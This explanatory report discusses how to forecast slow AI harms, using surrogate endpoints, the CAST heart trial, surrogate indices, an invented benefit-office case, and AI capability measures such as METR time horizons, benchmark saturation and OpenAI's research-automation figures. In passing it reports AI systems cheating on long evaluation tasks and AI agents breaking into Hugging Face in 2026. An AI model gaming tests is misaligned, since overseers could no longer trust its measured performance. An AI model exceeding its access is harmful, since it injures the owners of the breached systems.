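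The share of AI research that AI systems carry out would be the most direct evidence on takeoff. A fast rise would make rapid takeoff more plausible but would not prove it, because laboratories may need more automation just to maintain their present pace. A forecaster should therefore track both this share and what the research produces. Much of the public evidence comes from laboratory staff with reasons to emphasise AI's contribution, and the best records, such as code logs and internal productivity figures, belong to the companies. Sarma and colleagues suggest that laboratories share these records with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium.

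## Testing whether an early measure can stand in for a late outcome

An indicator can change how likely a forecaster thinks a harm is without showing how large the harm would be. If officials start overruling AI advice less often, a lasting loss of human influence may be more likely, but the size of the loss is still unknown. To estimate it, a forecaster needs a *surrogate*, an early measure that researchers can use, under certain conditions, to estimate a cause's effect on a late outcome. Doctors and economists have used surrogates for decades because they often can't wait for the outcome. A cancer trial that measures tumours can finish years before one that counts deaths, and a school board has to decide on class sizes long before its pupils start earning.

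### A heart trial in which the surrogate improved and more patients died

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death, so it was reasonable to expect that suppressing them would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. Investigators first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo.

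Encainide and flecainide improved the surrogate measure, but more patients died on them than on a placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die from any cause and 3.6 times as likely to die from an arrhythmia, the type of death the drugs were meant to prevent. The investigators stopped both drugs early.

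Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, which *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines as a treatment improving the surrogate, and a better surrogate going with a better outcome, yet the treatment making the outcome worse. The extra beats may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case removing them would do little good. The drugs also did harm that nobody could detect by counting beats. Even a milder side effect can make a surrogate useless. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a cancer drug whose lethal toxicity rises in proportion to its benefit, so the surrogate may improve while survival does not.

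### The Prentice condition

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed that an early measure should count as a surrogate for an outcome only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome. This rule was stricter than earlier practice, in which researchers often accepted any early measure that correlated well with the outcome.

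The working version of this rule is that, given the surrogate, the outcome is independent of the treatment. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the late outcome, the condition is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S), or Y ⊥ W | S

Under Prentice's condition, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received does not help predict the outcome. For the condition to hold in CAST, two patients with the same number of extra heartbeats would need to have the same chance of dying, whether or not they took the drug. Prentice wrote the condition in terms of the death rate at each point in time, given the surrogate's whole history up to that point. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, which excludes measures unrelated to it.

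A measure can meet this condition for one treatment and fail it for another. Blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking records might be a surrogate for lung cancer when judging a campaign against smoking, but would be useless for judging a pill that prevents lung cancer in smokers. Likewise, a measure that tracks one way AI reduces human influence may miss another.

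Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose researchers want to use diagnoses of advanced cancer as a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. They have to define "advanced" broadly enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrowly enough that women with one have the same risk whether or not they were screened. These aims conflict, and there may be no definition that achieves both. *SPIRIT-Surrogate*, a guideline for trial protocols, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

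### Combining several early measures

A treatment usually works in more ways than one measure can record. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. The method uses two datasets. The first comes from an experiment that recorded who received the treatment and their early measures, but ended before anyone could observe the outcome. The second is observational and records both early measures and outcomes for the same people, but does not need to record the treatment.

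The researcher starts with the observational data and estimates the average outcome for people with given early measures S and background characteristics X. This estimate is the surrogate index:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, observational data]

E stands for the average. The researcher then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the two groups. If the experiment assigned the treatment at random,

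estimated effect = average index of the treated group − average index of the untreated group

Suppose that smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2. In the observational data, each extra maths point is associated with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra reading point with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance. The estimated effect of smaller classes on the chance of finishing school is then 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5, or 4 percentage points. Researchers estimate the weights from the data, so they don't have to guess how much each score matters.

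This calculation gives the right answer, apart from chance error, if three assumptions hold. In the table, Y(1) and S(1) are what a person's outcome and early measures would be with the treatment, Y(0) and S(0) are what they would be without it, and D is the dataset the person belongs to.

| Assumption | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) given X, in the experiment | Nothing unrecorded affects both who gets the treatment and how they do |
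| Surrogacy | Y ⊥ W given S and X, in the experiment | The Prentice condition holds for the early measures taken together |
| Comparability | Y ⊥ D given S and X | The same early measures and background predict the same outcome in both datasets |

Random assignment ensures unconfoundedness. Surrogacy is harder to satisfy, because it fails if the treatment affects the outcome other than through the early measures, or if something unrecorded affects both the early measures and the outcome. Comparability also requires the observational data to cover the same range of early measures as the experiment. Otherwise, the researcher will be extrapolating.

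An early measure can also fail as a surrogate if how a person reached a given value of it affects what happens later. In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, the economist David McKenzie imagines a wage subsidy for young women in Jordan. Some of them would always work, some never would, and some would work only with the subsidy. Past records show that women who work at 23 usually still work at 30, so early employment looks like a good surrogate. But that pattern comes mostly from women who would always work, while the subsidy brings in women who work only when they receive it. An index based on those records would predict a lasting gain in employment that might disappear when the subsidy ends.

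Researchers usually can't check these assumptions with the data available, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications in that situation. Researchers therefore have to test the method on cases where they already know the treatment's effect on the late outcome.

### Two tests against known outcomes

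Athey and colleagues used a 1980s California job programme for welfare recipients, Greater Avenues for Independence. In Riverside, the treatment group had 4,405 people and the control group had 1,040, with nine years of records for both. Over those 36 quarters, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the late results from Riverside and built an index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them had taken part in the programme.

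| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far (points) | Nine-year effect estimated from the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index gave 6.1 points, close to the true 6.4. Projecting the early effect forward unchanged would have given 11.7. Athey and colleagues report a 35% reduction in standard errors, which measure how far chance could have moved an estimate. Their detailed employment results show a larger reduction, from 1.2 points to 0.6. The index can be more precise than the real outcome because it leaves out chance events in people's later careers.

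The test was easier than forecasting a distant harm. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, and about 30% of the total effect had already happened by then. The researchers also knew the right answer, so they could see that six quarters were enough and three were not. Still, the estimates stayed close to 6.4 as the researchers added more data, which suggests that six quarters was not just a lucky choice.

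When Athey and colleagues used the hidden data to check their assumptions, surrogacy passed at six quarters but comparability failed. People in Riverside had employment rates about one point lower than people elsewhere with the same early records and background. The estimate probably held up because a gap that affects the treated and untreated groups equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were compatible with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Without comparability, the range was a fall of 7.6 to a rise of 19.4. Both ranges include falls and rises, so dropping either assumption left it unclear whether the programme had helped.

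Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran a broader test in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, using nine randomised trials in poorer countries. The treatments included cash grants in Uganda, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan, and the trials followed people for 5 to 20 years. For each trial, Bernard and colleagues hid the late outcomes, fitted an index to the control group, and compared the resulting estimates with the real effects.

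The estimates were too low by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, when the average real effect was 0.105, so the index recovered only slightly more than half of the effect. (A standard deviation measures how much people's outcomes vary. Using it as the unit makes it possible to compare effects on school enrolment with effects on income.) All ten versions of the method tested were too low on average. The estimates' standard errors were only 52% as large as those of the trials, so a reader could easily have taken their precision as a sign that they were accurate.

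Bernard and colleagues suggest two causes of the bias. The trials had not measured every route from treatment to outcome, and the missing routes tended to affect the outcome in the same direction as the measured ones. The prediction models also pulled people's predicted outcomes towards the average, which shrank the predicted difference between the groups. An index that predicted outcomes well in the control group was no less biased than one that predicted them badly, because a measure can predict income very well without being affected by the treatment.

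Their test probably overstates how well the method would work in forecasting. They fitted the index to each trial's own control group, which made comparability about as safe as it can be, and a forecaster who has to borrow the index from another place or decade could get worse results. Bernard and colleagues say that a surrogate estimate could be treated as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That is fair if the effects through unmeasured routes go in the same direction as those through measured ones, but in CAST they did not.

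### Carrying a relation into a new period

Technology companies have far more experience than governments in predicting late effects from early ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A platform with more than 10 million monthly users typically runs at least 10,000 experiments a year, most too short to show the effects the company cares about.

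Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have been the same at two months in 95% of cases. This evidence supports using early measures, but it mostly concerns small changes to established products over a few months. The participants also said that the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself, may do badly for launches of new products and radical changes to existing ones.

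The exceptions also resemble slow-onset harms more than the typical experiment does. Facebook once removed some quality rules, including rules against clickbait, from its ranking system for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

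Using a past relation between an early measure and a late outcome in a new period requires comparability across time, meaning that the relation still holds. The platforms' experience suggests several ways this can fail. An index works best for the type of change it was built on, so one built from notification experiments could be badly misleading about changes to ranking. Even within one type, the relation goes out of date as the experiments change. People can also weaken the relation by acting on it. Suppose users who return after seven days tend to stay for months. A company that sends everyone a notification on the seventh day will get more returns, but a return will no longer predict a long stay as well as it did before.

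Later events in the old data can also bias the index. If people who did well early on later received more help, part of their eventual success came from that help, but the index treats all of it as if it came from the early measures. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) shows that this makes an index overstate what a new treatment will do, whereas the estimates in the nine trials were too low on average. A forecaster therefore can't correct every surrogate estimate by doubling it.

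A harmful result in one setting, like a successful one, does not establish what will happen in another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the CAST result, without direct evidence, from patients who had recently had heart attacks to people with quite different heart conditions.

### An invented example: AI advice in benefit offices

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A country installs an AI adviser in a randomly chosen half of its benefit offices. The other offices keep their older software, and officials there overrule 30% of its recommendations. Officials with the AI adviser overrule 10% of its recommendations. The late outcome is how much influence people have over each office's handling of claims in ten years, which a panel will score from 0 to 100.

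Records from before the AI adviser show that every 10-point fall in the overruling rate went with a 3-point fall in human influence ten years later. The surrogate estimate is

0.3 × (10 − 30) = −6 points

But the AI adviser also drafts each office's guidelines for assessing claims, and officials never see the options that it leaves out. This costs another 5 points of influence and has nothing to do with how often anyone overrules a recommendation:

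true effect = −6 (through decisions on cases) − 5 (through guidelines) = −11 points

The index therefore captures about half of the harm. The Prentice condition fails because, among offices with the same overruling rate, those with the AI adviser end up 5 points lower. Collecting ten times as many cases would only make the estimate of 6 more precise. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that treatments often bypass the surrogate, so this kind of failure is common.

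The bypass could also add to human influence. If the AI adviser's guidelines were clearer than the old ones and helped claimants to appeal, they might add 5 points, and the true loss would be 1 point rather than the 6 predicted by the index. If they added 8, human influence would rise by 2 points while the index still predicted a loss.

Even the 6 points that the index does capture may be wrong, for the same reason as in McKenzie's example. In the old records, officials who stopped overruling the software had mostly stopped checking it. Officials with the AI adviser may overrule it less because its advice is better, and still check every case. Suppose the loss through case decisions is then only 2 points. Adding the 5 from the guidelines gives a true loss of 7, so the forecast of 6 looks accurate only because two large errors nearly cancel. When Bernard and colleagues left background information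 out of their index, the new error similarly offset part of the existing one, but they advise against relying on such offsets.

The government could check this after two years instead of waiting ten. The panel would score influence in every office and compare offices that have the AI adviser with others that have the same overruling rate. If the offices with the adviser scored lower, that would suggest a route is missing from the index. Athey and colleagues recommend this kind of check, in which researchers use the early measures to predict an intermediate outcome before trusting them to predict the final one. The check could miss a route that takes more than two years to have any effect.

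The government could add a measure of the missing route by recording how often officials rewrite the AI adviser's guidelines. But it couldn't use the old records to decide how much weight to give that measure in the index, because the older software never wrote guidelines. Past records are less useful for setting weights when a harm depends more on something new about AI.

### Why there are no past cases to fit

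The benefit offices were a favourable case because there were many similar offices, random assignment and old records. A forecast about a whole country's government has none of these advantages. To fit an index, a researcher would need many countries in which AI had already reduced human influence, or had clearly failed to, along with each country's early measures from decades before. No such countries exist yet. There is also no record of human influence comparable to the thermometer records that climate scientists use to check proxies for past temperatures.

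Even technology companies find it difficult to test whether early measures can stand in for a late outcome. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a company that wants to build an index using only experiments needs at least as many long-running experiments as the index has measures, and many companies have too few relevant ones. No one can validate an index without some long-run results. The workshop concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

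Waiting for more countries to adopt AI would only partly help. Governments choose when to adopt it, and well-run states may adopt it earlier and be better at keeping officials accountable, which would make AI look safer than it is. AI is also spreading to most countries at about the same time, so few will be left for comparison. AI systems also keep changing, and one that advises officials one year may decide cases by itself a few years later. Once people know that a measure matters, they may manipulate it. For example, if the law required officials to overrule at least 10% of recommendations, they could meet the target by changing trivial details.

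### Faster local outcomes

The easiest substitute to test is an outcome that arrives within a few years in many separate places, such as offices, schools or firms. A government could introduce an AI system in randomly chosen offices, then switch it off for a week two years later to see whether officials can still decide cases alone. It could then check whether how often officials overruled the system in the first six months predicted which offices could manage without it. Studies of individual AI users can produce results even sooner. Sigerson and colleagues report that companies learn a great deal from even a few long-run experiments, so a handful of trials like this would be worth running.

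National harm is hard to predict from trials in individual offices. An office that has lost its skilled officials can borrow some from the next town, but not if every office loses them at once, so national harm could be much worse than the local trials suggest. It could also be milder, because voters and unions can force a change in national policy that no single office would make. A trial that compares offices can't measure either effect, since both would reach offices with and without AI.

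### Historical analogies

Researchers can test early measures on past changes whose late outcomes are known, such as the rise of rentier states and the mechanisation of weaving. However, these changes may not be comparable to those AI brings. Both left people with work that machines could not do, so the relation between early signs and late outcomes may have been weaker than it would be with AI. It might also have been stronger, because many of today's states have courts and elections that the earlier states lacked.

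Analogies are also an unrepresentative sample, because people remember the dramatic cases. Company experiments that run for years are similarly unrepresentative, because companies tend to end an experiment early when its results are very good or very bad.

Athey and colleagues propose a public "library" of indices that records which early measures have predicted which late outcomes across many studies. Researchers could build a historical version by testing one measure, such as the share of government revenue from taxes on wages, against as many episodes as possible. Cases where this share fell but citizens kept their influence would be especially useful, because they might show what else has to happen before citizens lose influence.

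### Several measures with different weaknesses

A forecaster can also combine measures that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser who counts clicks to predict sales. Clicks predict sales well for informative adverts, but clickbait adverts get clicks from people with no interest in the product. If the advertiser also recorded how long people stayed on the website, that would reveal much of the difference. In the benefit offices, the overruling rate falls both when advice improves and when officials stop checking it. The time officials spend on each case would help distinguish the two.

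Adding measures does not always help much, though. When Bernard and colleagues used only the best early measure in a simple regression, their estimates were too low by an average of 0.059 standard deviations. Using all the available measures reduced this only to 0.049. Extra measures help most when they cover a route to the outcome that the existing ones miss. The overruling rate, the time spent on each case and the number of successful appeals all concern decisions on individual claims, so an index of all three could still miss the whole effect of the guidelines.

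It is therefore better to list the possible routes first and find at least one measure for each before adding a second measure for any of them. Where a route has no usable measure, the forecaster can estimate a range by judgement. In the benefit offices, the forecaster might estimate a loss of 6 points through decisions on cases and anything from a gain of 2 to a loss of 8 through the guidelines, for a total loss of between 4 and 14 points. This range is much wider than the one a statistical program would calculate for the 6-point estimate alone, but it includes the true loss of 11.

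## Reading measures of AI capability

Measures of AI capability help a forecaster estimate when AI could replace people in a role. They do not show whether anyone will replace those people with AI, or whether people would lose influence as a result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, the sceptics and the worried experts both expected very capable AI this century. High test scores therefore give little evidence about which group is right, but they can change estimates of when a government or a union would need to be ready.

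An invented calculation shows how far capability evidence can move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster splits the risk that a country's citizens lose their influence for good by 2050 into three parts:

0.8 (AI can do most government work) × 0.5 (if so, the government replaces most officials) × 0.25 (if so, citizens lose their influence for good) = 0.1

If new results made it certain that AI could do the work, the forecast would rise only from 10% to 12.5%. The same results could change the forecast for an earlier date far more. If they raised the forecaster's probability that AI could do the work by 2035 from 20% to 80%, the forecast for 2035 would quadruple.

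### Computation and investment

Companies have to buy chips and build data centres before they can train a model, so computation and investment are among the earliest things a forecaster can observe. Sarma and colleagues rate both highly in their list of signals about when AGI might arrive.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computation | High | Necessary for capability but not sufficient |
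| Capital investment | High | Markets can overinvest or underinvest |
| Forecasts of AGI moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters are not a neutral sample |
| Continued gains from scaling up | Medium | New training methods could break the pattern |
| Specific predicted dates | Low | No track record |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Economists disagree, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

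A "high" rating means that a signal is consistent and independent. Sarma and colleagues say that the ratings do not measure how accurately a signal predicts a date. A signal can be consistent and still predict dates poorly, just as a bathroom scale can give the same reading every morning and still be a poor way to measure fitness.

Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent growth in what models can do has come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same computation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, including its later stages, and some of these models advanced the frontier. Because this is true of only most of the models, the largest may have used more, as Vladimir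 Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

This has consequences for regulators. When Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, it described 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly that the higher threshold had failed to cover a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He also said that computation remains an important foundation for AI research.

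The effects of computation and algorithms are also hard to separate. Some new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company using such a method would appear to have improved its algorithms even if it had only made its training runs larger.

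For slow harms, growth in computation mostly shows how much AI labour could be available. A ministry can't hand all its cases to AI if there are too few chips to run it. Growth in investment shows that companies expect customers, many of whom may be employers hoping to spend less on wages. Neither shows that the AI can do the job. A forecaster who relies on computation will underestimate the risk if algorithms improve quickly. The warning sign would be newer models beating older ones that used as much computation or more. Relying on investment could lead a forecaster to overestimate the risk during a bubble. The sign of that would be spending that keeps rising while customers cancel or fail to renew.

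### Time horizons

The best-known measure of performance is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the AI takes, which is usually several times shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some it has no reliable times and uses expert estimates. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve can be written as

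probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent has a 92% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon is three hours.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can be reliable on some of them and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always succeeded at could give it those straight away.

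The horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. METR's estimate of the growth rate rose after it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), or about sevenfold growth a year.

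The 12-hour reading is close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to locate the limit of its ability precisely. In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. If the 129-day trend has continued since February, the best public models would now have a horizon of about 60 hours, but starting from the ends of the confidence interval gives a range of 25 to 340 hours.

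*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

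That weakness matters for slow harms because much of people's influence lies in their judgement about what to do. A longer horizon on software tasks mainly means that software workers lose bargaining power sooner. It also lets a manager hand over a whole project and see only the result, so people no longer make the choices along the way. But METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. The human completion times also come from people new to the task, who are slower than an employee who knows the project.

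Time horizons can mislead because equal proportional increases in task length don't always mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A series of rapid doublings could partly reflect models passing through a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

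Cheating can also raise the horizon. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. Human review of successful runs would expose this error. Having experts grade the finished work would show where automatic tests overstate performance, which METR found falls substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

### Joining many tests into one index

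The research organisation Epoch AI takes a different approach and combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A score of 60% on one benchmark and 30% on another can't simply be averaged, because one may be much harder. Epoch's index instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of those taking them together. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, even when no model has taken every test. In its basic form,

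expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. The invented scores below use a = 1.

| Model | Old test, difficulty 0 | New test, difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, capability 0 | 50% | 5% |
| B, capability 3 | 95% | 50% |
| C, capability 5 | 99% | 88% |

Model B has taken both tests, so its scores show how much harder the new one is. Researchers could then compare model A with model C even if A had taken only the old test and C only the new one. The table also shows why tests need replacing, since B and C score almost the same on the old test but 38 points apart on the new one.

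Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on this index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two, and dates the change to April 2024. Its later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

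An index can also reveal the weaknesses of a simpler measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to write code and solve problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026) reports from Kaplan's reply that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

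A rise in the index suggests that AI will soon be able to do more kinds of work, but it doesn't show which kinds. If most of the benchmarks test mathematics and coding, the index could rise quickly while AI made little progress at settling benefit claims. Separate scores for each type of work would show this difference. The size of a rise is also hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that measures of AI capability lack the equal units of the Celsius scale, so a gain of ten points may mean more at one level than at another. Disputes over the shape of the curve depend partly on the choice of scale.

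### When a test stops being informative

A benchmark is most informative to a forecaster while models get some of it right and some of it wrong. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, compared with around 90% for human experts. Many later models scored in the high 80s, so the test could barely distinguish the strongest ones, a condition called saturation. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

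The climb from 43% was evidence of fast progress, but one more score in the high 80s provides very little evidence. Forecasters who expect rapid progress and those who expect a plateau would both predict such a score, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A flat line at the top of a chart may look like stagnation even while capability is still growing.

Harder replacement benchmarks may not stay useful for long either. ARC-AGI-2, published in 2025, is a set of abstract puzzles designed to resist memorisation. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% on it and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70%. Sarma and colleagues think it is unclear whether these scores reflect better abstract reasoning or better ways of handling this kind of puzzle.

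High scores may also come from training on the test. When researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option correctly 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have been trained on the questions. Laboratories can also have access to a test before they report a score on it. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only when OpenAI announced a result.

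A model that had memorised a test's answers would score lower on new questions written after its training. Unsolved problems are an even better check, because there is no answer to memorise. AI passed this check in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026) mentions. So the rise in mathematical ability is real, however much leaked questions inflated any one score. But the proof is a selected success, and without a count of failed attempts, it doesn't show how often AI would solve other unsolved problems.

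A proof like this gives forecasters of slow harms enough evidence that AI can do difficult intellectual work, but they still don't know whether it can do ordinary work reliably enough for an employer to stop checking it.

### Best performance and reliable performance

A model's best performance (what it can do at least some of the time) can be much higher than its reliable performance (what it does every time). On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, for example, GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about two-thirds of the tasks, but every time on only about one-third.

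The reliability of an AI system affects whether people keep their jobs and their influence over decisions. Suppose a benefit office receives 100,000 claims a year and its AI system decides 97% of them correctly. Officials would have to check every claim to find the 3,000 wrong decisions, unless the office could tell in advance which claims were risky. Those officials still understand the rules and can refuse to apply them. If reliability rose to 99.99%, there would be ten errors a year, and the office would have a strong financial reason to stop employing people to look for them.

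The gap widens as the required reliability rises. On the curve with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon would be about seven minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would be sensitive to any broken tasks. It finds that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher reliability.

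Reliable performance is therefore a better guide than best performance to when AI could take over a role completely. But employers do not have to wait for it. An organisation under pressure to cut costs may replace its staff with a system that makes more mistakes, particularly if the people harmed cannot switch to another provider. A forecaster could detect this by comparing the system's error rate when organisations remove human checks with the error rate of the people who used to do the work.

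### AI's share of AI research

Automating AI research could make other jobs replaceable sooner than expected from current trends. AI laboratories are also among the first organisations to hand much of their skilled work to AI, so studying them gives an early view of which decisions people keep for themselves.

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, this rate rose from 13% to 35%. The task lengths are estimates, and OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. The 46% is therefore a success rate on delegated tasks of one length, not the share of OpenAI's research that AI performs.

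These figures can be roughly compared with METR's by fitting the same kind of curve to the middle of each range. This gives a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. Both are far below the 12 hours that METR estimated for a model released in February, but the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon would have risen only from about 13 minutes to 17. These estimates rest on just four numbers, and the 80% horizons lie outside the range those numbers cover, so only the general pattern deserves any weight.

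The pattern does fit Naam's (2026) criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than benchmarks do, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. Part of the gap is expected, since METR itself cautions that real work is messier than test tasks. Naam's evidence on reliability is more troubling for anyone who uses METR's trend to predict when AI will replace workers, because METR expects reliable performance to keep pace with the trend.

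The choice of tasks could distort the OpenAI figures in either direction. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of both, the overall success rate would be 52%. If researchers learned to delegate monitoring four times as often as coding, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers might also give better agents harder work, which would hide real progress. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected the results, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI could measure the effect by giving each new model the same fixed sample of past tasks.

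Success rates also depend on how doubtful cases are counted. The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in OpenAI's previous report left out uncertain outcomes, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. In that report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet this definition and still fail most half-day tasks, because the definition describes what the system can do at its best.

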